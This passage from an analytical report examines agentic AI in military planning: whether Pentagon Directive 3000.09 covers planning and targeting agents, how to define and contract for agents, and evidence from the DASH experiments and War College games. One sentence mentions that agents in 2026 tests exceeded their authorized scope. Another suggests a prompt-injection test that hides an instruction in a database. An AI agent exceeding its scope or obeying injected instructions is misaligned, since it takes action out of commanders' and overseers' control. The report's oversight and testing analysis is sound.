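- supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

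The policy therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, contrary to several news reports. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports that it has fielded any. Both can be true if no such weapon has passed the review. The absence of a ban matters more for the future, because three officials could approve such a weapon without changing the policy.

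The 2023 revision of the directive made the text longer and the procedure clearer, with a flowchart and a working group to advise reviewers, but according to Breaking Defense (2023) it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for not binding the CIA, which has used armed drones, and asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and its waivers rare.

### Has the directive changed since January 2023?

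The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3 without any public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but the public may not see the change.

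In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document for a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without specifying which decisions count as critical.

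Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of any AI inside a weapon system, including tests against an enemy who adapts. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, which is too broad. The claim is much closer to the truth for a language model that helps a headquarters plan.

### Which parts of an agentic chain does it reach?

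The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. These exclusions cover most of what agents would do in the fishing boat example. The table applies the directive's 2023 text to several possible steps.

| Step | Does the directive apply? | Is a senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent redirects an unarmed surveillance drone | No, because the drone is unarmed | No |
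| Agents rank alerts, draft options and run simulations | Probably not, unless the software is part of a weapon system | No |
| An agent breaks into the boat's computers | No, because this is a cyber capability | No |
| The ship automatically jams attack drones | Yes, if the jammer counts as a weapon system | No |
| The ship's guns shoot down the drones under supervision | Yes | No |
| A missile homes in on a boat that an officer selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
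| Armed drones search the strait and attack any boat that looks hostile | Yes, as an autonomous weapon system | Yes, twice |

In the attack on the truck, Fury's classification under the directive depends on who chooses the target. If the commander who approved the plan had selected that particular truck, Fury would count as semi-autonomous. If Fury could replace the truck with another vehicle it chose itself, it would be autonomous and would normally need both senior approvals before an American unit could use it.

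Just Security describes a harder version, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The brigade selected a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to that group. An agent that keeps revising its plan would run into this problem often, because each revision could take it a little further from what the commander approved.

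An agent that shapes a target list but never releases a weapon is more likely to fall outside the directive entirely. Suppose an agent picks five targets out of forty, and an officer approves all five. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or specific group "for engagement", and in ordinary language the agent did most of the identifying. But the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons find possible targets and point them out to operators, as long as an operator controls the decision to select. The officer's approval therefore counts as the selection, even if the officer knows nothing about the other thirty-five.

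A targeting agent may not count as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. An agent that serves bombers, ships and artillery belongs to no single weapon, and each of them could fire without it. On this reading, the directive does not cover the agent, and the missile eventually fired is a semi-autonomous weapon that needs no senior review.

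To close this gap, Bondar and Mande argue in the CSIS report that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include software that chooses targets and directs drones, because that is where the lethal decision is made. They find support in the June memorandum, which requires AI systems in general, not only munitions, to be controllable. It defines this as people being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action.

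Bondar and Mande's new definition would still not cover the target-list agent as long as an officer approved each strike, because it applies only to agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the target-list agent, but also one that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers, and three senior officials could not review every agent covered by so broad a rule. A rule for software that adds, removes or ranks targets would be narrower, though buyers and testers would still need a definition they could apply.

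One objection to reviewing target-selection software as a weapon is that intelligence officers have always drawn up shortlists for commanders without such a review. But an analyst who overlooks a kind of target affects one section's lists, while the same fault in shared software could affect every headquarters that uses it. Officers at those headquarters also couldn't catch the fault by comparing lists with each other, because all their lists would have it.

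### Is agentic warfare new?

Scale AI argues that fifty years of military software made command faster without changing its nature, and that agents are "a definitive break from the past". In its view, people now make the first attempt at interpreting events and planning a response, with support from software. With agents, software would propose the interpretation and the response, and people would judge both. Scale AI sells this kind of software, but its argument has substance.

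Agentic warfare differs most clearly from earlier military autonomy in its use of general-purpose models. The engineers of Aegis had to decide in advance what the system would treat as a threat, and DART could schedule transport but could not read an intelligence report. Unlike any of the older systems in the table, an agent built on a language model can take on a job that nobody prepared it for, read a message in any format, and move from intelligence to supply to drafting orders in a single run.

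The historical account in Scale AI's paper supports the case for continuity. The paper begins with the Dowding System, the British air-defense network of 1940. Radar operators reported approaching bombers, women in an underground "filter room" combined the reports into one picture, and headquarters used the picture to send up fighters. Scale AI calls this the blueprint for command today and says the process is still "fundamentally the same". In the agentic version it proposes, software detects a sign of attack, checks it against other data, alerts people, redirects sensors and prepares responses. Most of these stages resemble those of 1940, but far fewer people would carry them out.

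The underlying computer science is also older than the marketing suggests. Rickli and Knappe cite two planning programs from the 1970s, STRIPS (1971) and NOAH. They also note that the standard parts of an agent resemble those of Soar, a program architecture from the 1980s that researchers later used to build simulated fighter pilots.

STRIPS, an older planning program, breaks a goal into steps by itself, as an agent does, but a programmer must first describe the current situation, the goal and each possible action. The description of an action includes what must be true before it and what will be true after it. For example, driving a truck from the depot to the bridge requires the truck to be at the depot, and afterwards the truck is at the bridge. STRIPS then searches for a series of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal.

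But STRIPS plans only from the description its programmer wrote. If the bridge has collapsed and the description does not mention it, the program will still send the truck across. A language-model agent might find the collapse in a message from a local unit and look for a ferry, but it might also overlook the message or invent a ferry. When the description is accurate and complete, a STRIPS plan is certain to reach the goal, while a language model's plan may still fail. Designers have partly compensated for this by combining language models with older, rule-based software, as in GenWar.

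Most of these abilities are old. Air-defense systems had combined all four functions by the 1980s, and STRIPS could plan its own steps in 1971. No earlier military system applied these abilities to such a wide range of tasks. This is a change in what software can attempt, but it is weaker evidence for a new kind of war, because the agents the Pentagon has described so far mostly write documents, search data and suggest options. Rickli and Knappe also find that many uses of agents are still experimental and that their effectiveness has been rather limited.

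One way to test whether agentic systems are new is to give the same agents a supply problem and then an air-defense problem, changing their permissions but not their code. DART could have attempted only the supply problem, and Aegis only the air-defense problem. A language-model agent would produce answers to both, but staff would have to check whether they were any good.

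## Which definition could buyers, testers and lawyers use?

If a military contract asks only for "agentic capabilities", the supplier decides whether to deliver a chatbot, a planning system that drafts options, or software that sends armed drones to a target. Testers would check a chatbot mainly for false answers and leaks of sensitive information. With a planning system, they would also need to find out which options it tends to leave out. Software that directs armed drones needs live trials, and a lawyer has to review it as part of a weapon.

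*Lost in Definition*, a CSIS policy brief by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, says suppliers can exploit the confusion by calling simple automation an agent to charge more for it, or by calling a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny. It gives no example of either happening in a defense contract. Jensen also co-wrote two of the main texts promoting agentic warfare, but this brief had no direct sponsor.

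The evidence that people use the word loosely is stronger. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) said that users of GenAI.mil had deployed "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" in six months. A year earlier, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025) listed Thunderforge in the same table of agentic tools as ClickUp Brain and Asana Intelligence, which help offices manage projects. Lan Guan, chief AI officer at the consulting firm Accenture, told Fortune (2025) that clients who used to ask for generative AI were now asking for agents, but that "a lot of these things are still the same thing."

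### What companies mean by an agent

CSIS compared definitions from leading companies, including Google, IBM, OpenAI and McKinsey, on seven features:

- autonomy: whether the system can act by itself on general guidance;
- a language model: whether the system has to rely on one;
- learning: whether it must update its behavior from feedback;
- memory: whether it must keep information to suit its user's needs;
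- planning: whether it can break guidance into tasks and subtasks;
- collaboration: whether it works with people or other software;
- perception: whether it can take in new data and react to its surroundings.

Autonomy was the only feature that all the companies required, but they disagreed about what it means. IBM and Amazon Web Services describe a range from agents that follow strict rules to agents that learn from their past actions. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model to write a sonnet has used a rudimentary agent.

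Inria (2026), a French computing research institute, found more agreement. The definitions it quotes all include autonomy and the orchestration of several agents. Its sources include academic papers and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, so researchers may agree with each other more than companies do.

A checklist of features would work poorly in a contract. If the buyer required any five of the seven features, a chatbot that does nothing until someone types could pass, because it runs on a language model, remembers earlier conversations, writes step-by-step plans, works with a person and reads uploaded documents. Aegis, the naval air-defense system, can fire missiles by itself but might fail because it has only autonomy and perception.

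### Where should a regulator look?

CSIS distinguishes three views of agency, and a regulator would inspect something different under each. The fishing boat that agents mistook for a drone carrier shows how the views differ.

The internalist view places agency inside the model. A regulator who held this view would study the model's benchmark scores, its robustness to unusual inputs, and its technical safeguards. In the strait case, the regulator would test whether the image model can tell a warm generator from an attack drone.

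In the embodied view, agency lies in a system's interaction with its environment. The regulator would run increasingly difficult field trials and certify the conditions in which the system is safe. These trials might show that the surveillance drone's camera works well at night but badly at dawn.

In the relational view, agency comes from how software, people and institutions work together. The regulator would ask why an uncertain identification reached the planning agents as a fact, and whether a junior officer could have questioned it. The regulator would also examine staff training, doctrine, purchasing incentives, and who is responsible for mistakes.

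CSIS prefers the relational view for military use. It argues that a headquarters could install a simple planning assistant and later find that officers debate their options less and no longer know who is responsible for a bad one. The software might still have passed every test of the model. INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University in Washington, supports part of this argument, saying that superior decisions depend less on better sensors or faster weapons than on control over which data and options reach commanders.

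Both arguments are plausible, but neither institute compares relational inspections with ordinary testing to see which finds more faults. CSIS would keep the other two kinds of inspection for narrower purposes, which seems necessary because interviews with staff would not reveal, for example, that a camera fails at dawn.

### Six questions for three systems

CSIS proposes classifying systems by asking six questions. The hardest to understand is how choices made at different times, from the original design to the latest change in procedure, affect what the system produces now.

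The table applies the questions to three imagined systems. The chat assistant can only reply to its user. The planning system searches databases, runs simulations and shows options to a commander. The drone system carries out a plan that a commander has approved, as Fury did in Scout AI's demonstration, but it can also change targets.

| Question | Chat assistant | Planning system that only proposes | System that directs armed drones |
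|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it in the workflow? | Beside it, answering questions | Between intelligence and the commander's decision | After the decision, carrying it out |
| What can it do without approval? | Write a reply | Search, simulate and discard options | Move drones, change targets and strike |
| Who or what does it work with? | One person | Several agents and a staff | Agents on the drones and one operator |
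| Who is responsible? | The officer who uses the answer | The staff who check the options and the commander who chooses | The commander, the operator and those who set the system's limits |
| Which earlier choices affect it? | The model's training and the current conversation | The choice of databases and scoring rules | Training in target recognition, and an approval given before launch |
| Which human routines change? | Looking things up and drafting | Arguing over options | Flying, watching sensors and calling off strikes |

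The oversight a system needs depends most on the answer about authority. The drone system can kill people without further approval, so it needs a legal review and trials against an enemy who adapts. Because it can choose targets, it would normally also need the two senior approvals in Directive 3000.09.

Neither the planning system nor the chat assistant can send an order, but the planning system's place in the workflow means it determines which options the commander sees. Testers should therefore compare the options that staffs produce with and without the system, as well as the time they take. CSIS recommends studies of this kind, which measure effects on decision speed, decision quality and accountability.

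If several agents work together, testers also need to plant an error in one agent's output and see how far it spreads. The answer about human routines affects training, because officers who no longer draft their own options will need to practice doing so.

The questions about responsibility and time are less useful for classifying systems. Every system, even a chat assistant, needs a responsible person and a record of who chose its data.

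CSIS calls the result a taxonomy, but the brief contains only questions and leaves the classes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Pentagon's AI office and the White House budget office. It suggests that powerful agents with access to critical systems should face rigorous scenarios, attacks by testers and exercises with their users, while "low-autonomy advisory tools" could face less testing. The planning system sounds like an advisory tool, but it is also the kind of software that CSIS says can quietly change a headquarters. CSIS partly solves this problem by requiring studies of organizational effects for both groups, though a hurried test office might still skip them for a tool labeled "advisory".

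### One product in two classes

Suppose a theater command and a battalion buy the same planning system. At the command, forty officers spend a week looking for faults in the system's options and adding options of their own. At the battalion, a captain has ten minutes and passes the top option to the commander. The software has far more influence over the battalion's decision, but a purely technical definition would not reflect that difference.

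The supplier, however, has sold one product and cannot know when signing the contract which class the product will fall into. The class could also change later without a software update. For example, if the officers at the theater command gradually stopped writing their own options, their system would need the same safeguards as the battalion's.

Some of the six answers are also much easier to put in a contract than others. A supplier can promise that its software cannot send messages outside the headquarters, and a tester can check this, but whether junior officers will challenge the software is beyond the supplier's control. CSIS wants suppliers to fill in "agent capability sheets", which should work well for describing permissions and tools but badly for describing how staff will use the software.

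*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators usually test and certify an autonomous technology for one activity, but an agent is a general-purpose technology that buyers can adapt to many. Its behavior can also drift as it interacts with people and other software. A single classification at purchase would therefore become less reliable the longer the unit used the system.

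### Grading systems instead

Some researchers grade agents by degree instead of using a yes-or-no definition. Friar and Payne, writing for a Pentagon-sponsored information center, adopt the four components of agency from Shavit and colleagues. The center limits research for inquiries like theirs to four hours, so their choice is not official policy.

A high agency score does not mean that a system is dangerous. An assistant that books complicated trips could score well above a sea mine, so a buyer who used the score to decide how much testing to do would test the assistant more thoroughly than the mine.

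Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by what is left for the user to do.

1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice.
4. Approver: the agent asks the user only to approve certain steps.
5. Observer: the user watches and can at most stop the agent.

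This scale is easier to use in a contract because designers can set the level separately from the agent's abilities. A buyer could order a very capable planning agent that always stops for approval. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates of autonomy, from which a buyer could learn how independently an agent operates. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that levels help determine where oversight is needed, but notes that the field has no standard way to measure them.

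The user's role is still a poor guide to the possible harm. The user is an observer whether an agent files memos without approval or launches missiles without approval. A useful grade would have to combine the user's role with the worst thing the system could do before anyone stopped it.

Testers could also mistake capability for autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs. An unsupervised agent that performs poorly would score low on these benchmarks, even though it is highly autonomous.

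Inspectors can avoid this by reading the program that runs the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a pilot of this method, using a scale based on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspecting the code would let a buyer look for missing approval points before connecting the software to anything dangerous. But the supplier would have to hand over its code, and inspectors would have to reread it after every important update.

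*Mind the Gap* (2026) criticizes laws that treat autonomy as a matter of degree. It argues that a model that runs in a loop with tools differs in kind from one that answers once, and that regulation should cover the parts that make the loop work: standing instructions, permissions, the barriers that isolate the software, and the orchestration code. Suppliers can list all of these in a contract. But the planning system and the drone system both run in loops, so a lawyer would still need to know what actions each loop can trigger.

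### Official definitions

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy does not define "agent", though it uses the word for both office software and a network that extends to carrying out strikes. The June presidential memorandum defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "controllability", but not "agent". Friar and Payne searched military websites in 2025 and found no mention of "agentic warfare".

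Other government bodies did publish definitions in 2026:

- NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative model with software and tools that let it take "discretionary actions".
- OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates AI agents from agentic AI, which generally consists of several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods.
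- Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the world, make decisions and act.
- Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added agentic AI to its technical standard for government. The standard describes a layer that coordinates one or more agents, controls their tools and includes human oversight.

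The next table applies these definitions to the same three systems.

| Definition | Chat assistant | Planning system that only proposes | System that directs armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | No | Unclear | Yes, if it uses a generative model |
| OECD, for agentic AI | No | Yes, if it has several agents | Yes, if it has several agents |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No | Yes | Yes |
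| Digital Transformation Agency | No | Probably | Only if it includes human oversight |

All four definitions exclude the chat assistant, so they agree with each other more than the companies do. The planning system is harder to classify. NIST asks only about agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside their own system, and software that reads databases and displays options might not cause any. NIST's notice might therefore not cover the main product companies sell for agentic warfare. That is reasonable for a notice seeking advice on computer security, but it would be a serious gap in a rule about military planning.

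NIST's definition also leaves out a drone swarm that runs on fixed rules without a generative model, however deadly the swarm is. The Digital Transformation Agency's definition describes a well-managed system, so taken literally, it would exclude a system with no human oversight, the kind that most needs regulation.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance defines agentic AI and tells organizations to use it only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote the guidance, yet the Pentagon's Agent Network is meant to help commanders find targets. The guidance does not bind the military, but it gives program managers a reason to describe their software as "decision support" instead of agentic.

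### What to write in the contract

Buyers, testers and lawyers could do most of their work without agreeing on what "agentic" means. The contract for the planning system could state that the software may read three named databases and start simulations, must record every option it discards, and may not send messages outside the headquarters. It could also require the supplier to report any new tool or change of model.

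Testers could turn each line into a test, for instance by hiding an instruction in a database and checking whether the software tries to send a message. Lawyers could check the same list for anything that affects the use of force, including the power to remove or rank targets. They would not need a new legal category, which might only add to the dispute over "autonomous weapons" that Just Security describes.

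The unit that uses the software would then answer CSIS's six questions. Its officers could do so before first use, and again when the permissions, the model or the staff's habits change. The theater command and the battalion would work under the same contract but could have different rules for checking the options. This arrangement would keep most of the benefit of the relational view without asking a supplier to promise how officers will behave.

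The June memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and those methods could include a common list of permissions. But unless Congress required the capability sheets by law, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive them for the most rushed programs.

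## Do agents plan and decide well enough?

In published tests, AI tools draft parts of a military plan much faster than people do, but it is less clear whether the drafts are as good. Most of the tests are small, and many come from organizations that want the software to succeed. None of the tests described here compares a chain of agents with an ordinary staff through the whole process, from the first report to the final order.

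### Three staffs on paper

The first key finding of the CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer is "Adaptive wins," which refers to the Adaptive Staff, one of three designs for a headquarters that uses agents. In the Networked Staff, each section still handles its own field, such as intelligence or logistics, but works through an agent, and people review what the agents offer the commander. In the Relational Staff, rival groups of agents each produce a whole plan, and the commander chooses among the plans. In the Adaptive Staff, a few officers work with a planning agent, while other agents keep correcting its plans as supplies and the enemy's movements change.

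No headquarters tried any of these designs. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a library of more than 200 texts, including American and Chinese doctrine. They asked each model how the three staffs would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of precision strikes and a landing. The models also produced the scores, 90 for each design. In three workshops in winter 2024, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed what the models had written.

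| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer write that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but in their figures the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario. They also report an overall average of 4.39 for the Adaptive Staff, although its three scenario scores average 4.23 when weighted equally.

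A bigger problem is that language models were judging how useful language models would be. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that the models assumed some of the answer, for instance that AI could spot patterns in Chinese naval movements. The differences between the designs are statistically significant, which suggests that the same three models would score them similarly again, but not that a real staff would perform better.

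The report also gives no scores for a conventional staff, so it has no measured comparison to support another of its key findings, that small staffs with agents produced more viable options faster than "larger legacy organizations". The three designs are still reasonable candidates for a real experiment, and Jensen and Strohmeyer's main recommendation is to run a series of such experiments.

### The 36 percent claim

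In the test that Newsroom America reported, planning teams with agents finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. This is the most favorable result for agents, but also the hardest to check, because Newsroom America did not name the organization behind the test.

The subject needs a test with control groups and a measure of quality, but the original study does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many planners took part, which model they used, or who judged their work. The figure circulates mainly through Scale AI, which repeats it on a product page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*.

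A sponsored advertisement for Scale AI's eBook *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* also extends the claim to "strategic and operational planning time" in general. Mission analysis is only the second of the seven steps in the Joint Planning Process. If it takes a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36 percent saves only 9 percent of the total. Even the original wording is ambiguous, because a team that works 36 percent faster, at 1.36 times the usual speed, needs only about 26 percent less time.

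### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a much weaker experiment on the same planning step, run at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis by the usual method, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built a set of agents on Palantir's Vantage platform, using models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One agent covered the whole problem, one specialized in intelligence, a third combined their work, and a fourth turned the results into a briefing.

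The fourteen students took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or 4 person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents.

Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90 percent when slides that relied on visuals were excluded. The agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the students, but they could only describe maps, not draw them. The intelligence section, which depends on maps, was rated only 30 percent equivalent. The briefing also lacked some risk assessments because the students had not instructed the agents to include them.

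Weist and Kepley define 100 percent as an exact match with the human product, so the score measures similarity more than quality. An agent that found a danger the students had missed could lose points for it. Weist and Kepley also do not identify the raters or say whether they knew which team produced each briefing. A single trial cannot separate the effect of the agents from the effect of team size, since two people without agents might also have finished sooner than fourteen. The trial is decent evidence that agents save a lot of drafting time, but its evidence on the quality of the drafts is weak.

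### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has made more direct comparisons in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build a planning tool, and the Air Force compares the results with those of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

In Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the colonel who led the first experiment said that machine support had dramatically cut decision times. In the second experiment, in July 2025, seven teams, six of them from industry, had to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official account, and a general gave a more cautious one in Breaking Defense's *Air Force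 AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third experiment, in September 2025, which added Canadian and British personnel and a wider range of problems.

| Experiment | Task | Machines | People alone | Quality of the machines' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Battle management decisions | About seven times faster | Baseline | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
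| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | "On par" with people, though some options would not work |
| DASH 3 | Courses of action for varied problems | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent valid; people 48 percent |

The two accounts of DASH 2 can both be true, because people's plans contain mistakes too. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the machines' errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. An officer in a hurry could easily miss a mistake like that. The U.S. Department of War said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. That is encouraging for developers, but it also means one oversight in the code had made at least a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

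Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer spent one minute checking each solution, a single problem would take five hours. A commander can use only a few solutions, so at that volume the ranking software matters more than the software that generates them.

The DASH 3 result is the most impressive in the series, but it compares the best of several tools with the typical performance of people. Typical crews would also look worse next to the best human crew. Neither the Air Force's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) includes scores for the other tools.

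Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the project, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The Air Force chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents shortly beforehand, and the people forgot or misremembered some of them. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, which somebody would have to do in the time available in a real crisis.

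Weather had caused errors in DASH 2. The third experiment included it only through effects that organizers announced, such as a closed airfield. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts), but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her description is probably a better guide to how officers would use such a tool than the 97 percent figure. The quality of the first draft matters so much because the staff will build on it.

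### When a flawed draft comes first

A bad starting point can mislead a whole team instead of saving it time. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe seeing this in a game at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. The game was part of a course for officers who staff the Army's largest regional headquarters. One team had Donovan, Scale AI's platform, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

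Because of problems in earlier games, the organizers discouraged the team from using the software at first. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. Its plan looked sound but required resources they did not have. They noticed this only after 30 minutes of play, and even then one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the delay nearly cost the team the game.

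Psychologists call the first effect anchoring. People stay close to the first answer they see, even after they learn it is wrong. The player's defense of the plan is closer to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

In a second exercise, on July 1, Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the leap of imagination that an unprecedented situation requires. The exercise is poor evidence for such a general claim, because the students missed Taiwan too. It does show that Donovan failed to suggest an idea its users had missed, although its sellers promise that it will supply such ideas.

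Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They don't report how many people played or how teams without Donovan performed, so the games can show that anchoring happens but not how often. Human planners can also anchor a team, especially if they outrank everyone else on it.

Other military schools have seen more varied results. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, they sometimes disregarded its contributions because of group dynamics and their own expertise. In an Army case described by the Modern War Institute at West Point, an operations officer brought an AI-drafted mission analysis to a briefing instead of a folder of notes. People still had to check the essential tasks, assumptions and risks. Faster drafting is therefore an advantage only if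 the team neither trusts the draft too much nor ignores it.

### What do newer models change?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it was already an old model when the War College tested it. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticize Donovan for lacking computational and geospatial reasoning, meaning it could not reliably calculate or work with distances and terrain. The same faults, along with an unreliable memory, had appeared in an earlier game with officers from US Army North. Software that lets an agent call a calculator or a mapping program can fix much of this.

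Recent models can also work on their own for much longer. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the estimate at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks, which cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours.

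A planner who dismisses agents because of GPT-4o is therefore relying on outdated evidence. But METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and related fields, where a program can often check the answer and no enemy is trying to spoil the work. A success rate of 50 percent is also far too low for most military purposes. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real risks are not that even, but for any agent, the tasks it can complete half the time are much longer than those it can complete almost every time.

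Few results from military planning tests with the newest models are public. The studies by Huang and colleagues and by Vidra and colleagues appeared in 2026 but included no human planners. The Air Force ran MASH, a follow-on to DASH, in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported in July that the service had seen faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines but was still analyzing the data.

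In a later two-week DASH experiment, a member of the Space Force led a crew of Air Force battle managers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A government-owned orchestrator let competing companies' applications run in a single test environment. This could make later comparisons fairer, because every tool would receive the same data in the same way.

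Newer models do not remove the danger of anchoring and may increase it, because users may stop checking a model that makes only one mistake in a hundred plans. More capable agents can also do more harm when they ignore their limits. In 2026, developers reported tests in which agents exceeded their authorized scope.

### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable agent can fail often if a job has many steps. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that one uncorrected error ruins the result, and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more or less likely. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then:

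P(all steps succeed) = *p*ⁿ

An agent with a 99 percent chance of success at each step has an 82 percent chance of completing 20 steps without a failure. If its chance of success at each step drops to 95 percent, its chance of completing all 20 falls to 36 percent.

A checker that catches and corrects 80 percent of errors would reduce an error rate of 5 percent per step to 1 percent, and a rate of 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

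| Success per step | 20 steps, no checker | 20 steps with checker | 50 steps, no checker | 50 steps with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 61% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% | 8% | 61% |

The checker makes a mediocre agent as dependable as a much better one, but it also raises false alarms, which the table leaves out. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct steps, a 20-step chain will produce about one false alarm per run on average, and people who see constant false alarms tend to ignore the real ones.

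Drafting courses of action, the task tested in DASH 3, is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for making an executable plan. If every step were as reliable as the winning tool, at 97 percent, all 13 would succeed about 67 percent of the time. By the same formula, people who get each step right 48 percent of the time would finish a sound plan about once in 14,000 attempts. Human staffs do better than that because they notice mistakes and go back to fix them. An agent that can do the same will also beat the formula, so its ability to recover may matter more than its accuracy on any single step.

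The formula also fails when errors have a common cause. In the fishing boat case, a single false identification caused errors in the planning agents, the simulator and the checking agent. At the extreme, one false premise arises 5 percent of the time and corrupts all 20 steps, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step still succeeds 95 percent of the time, but the whole chain now succeeds 95 percent of the time instead of 36, so shared errors can make a system look very dependable.

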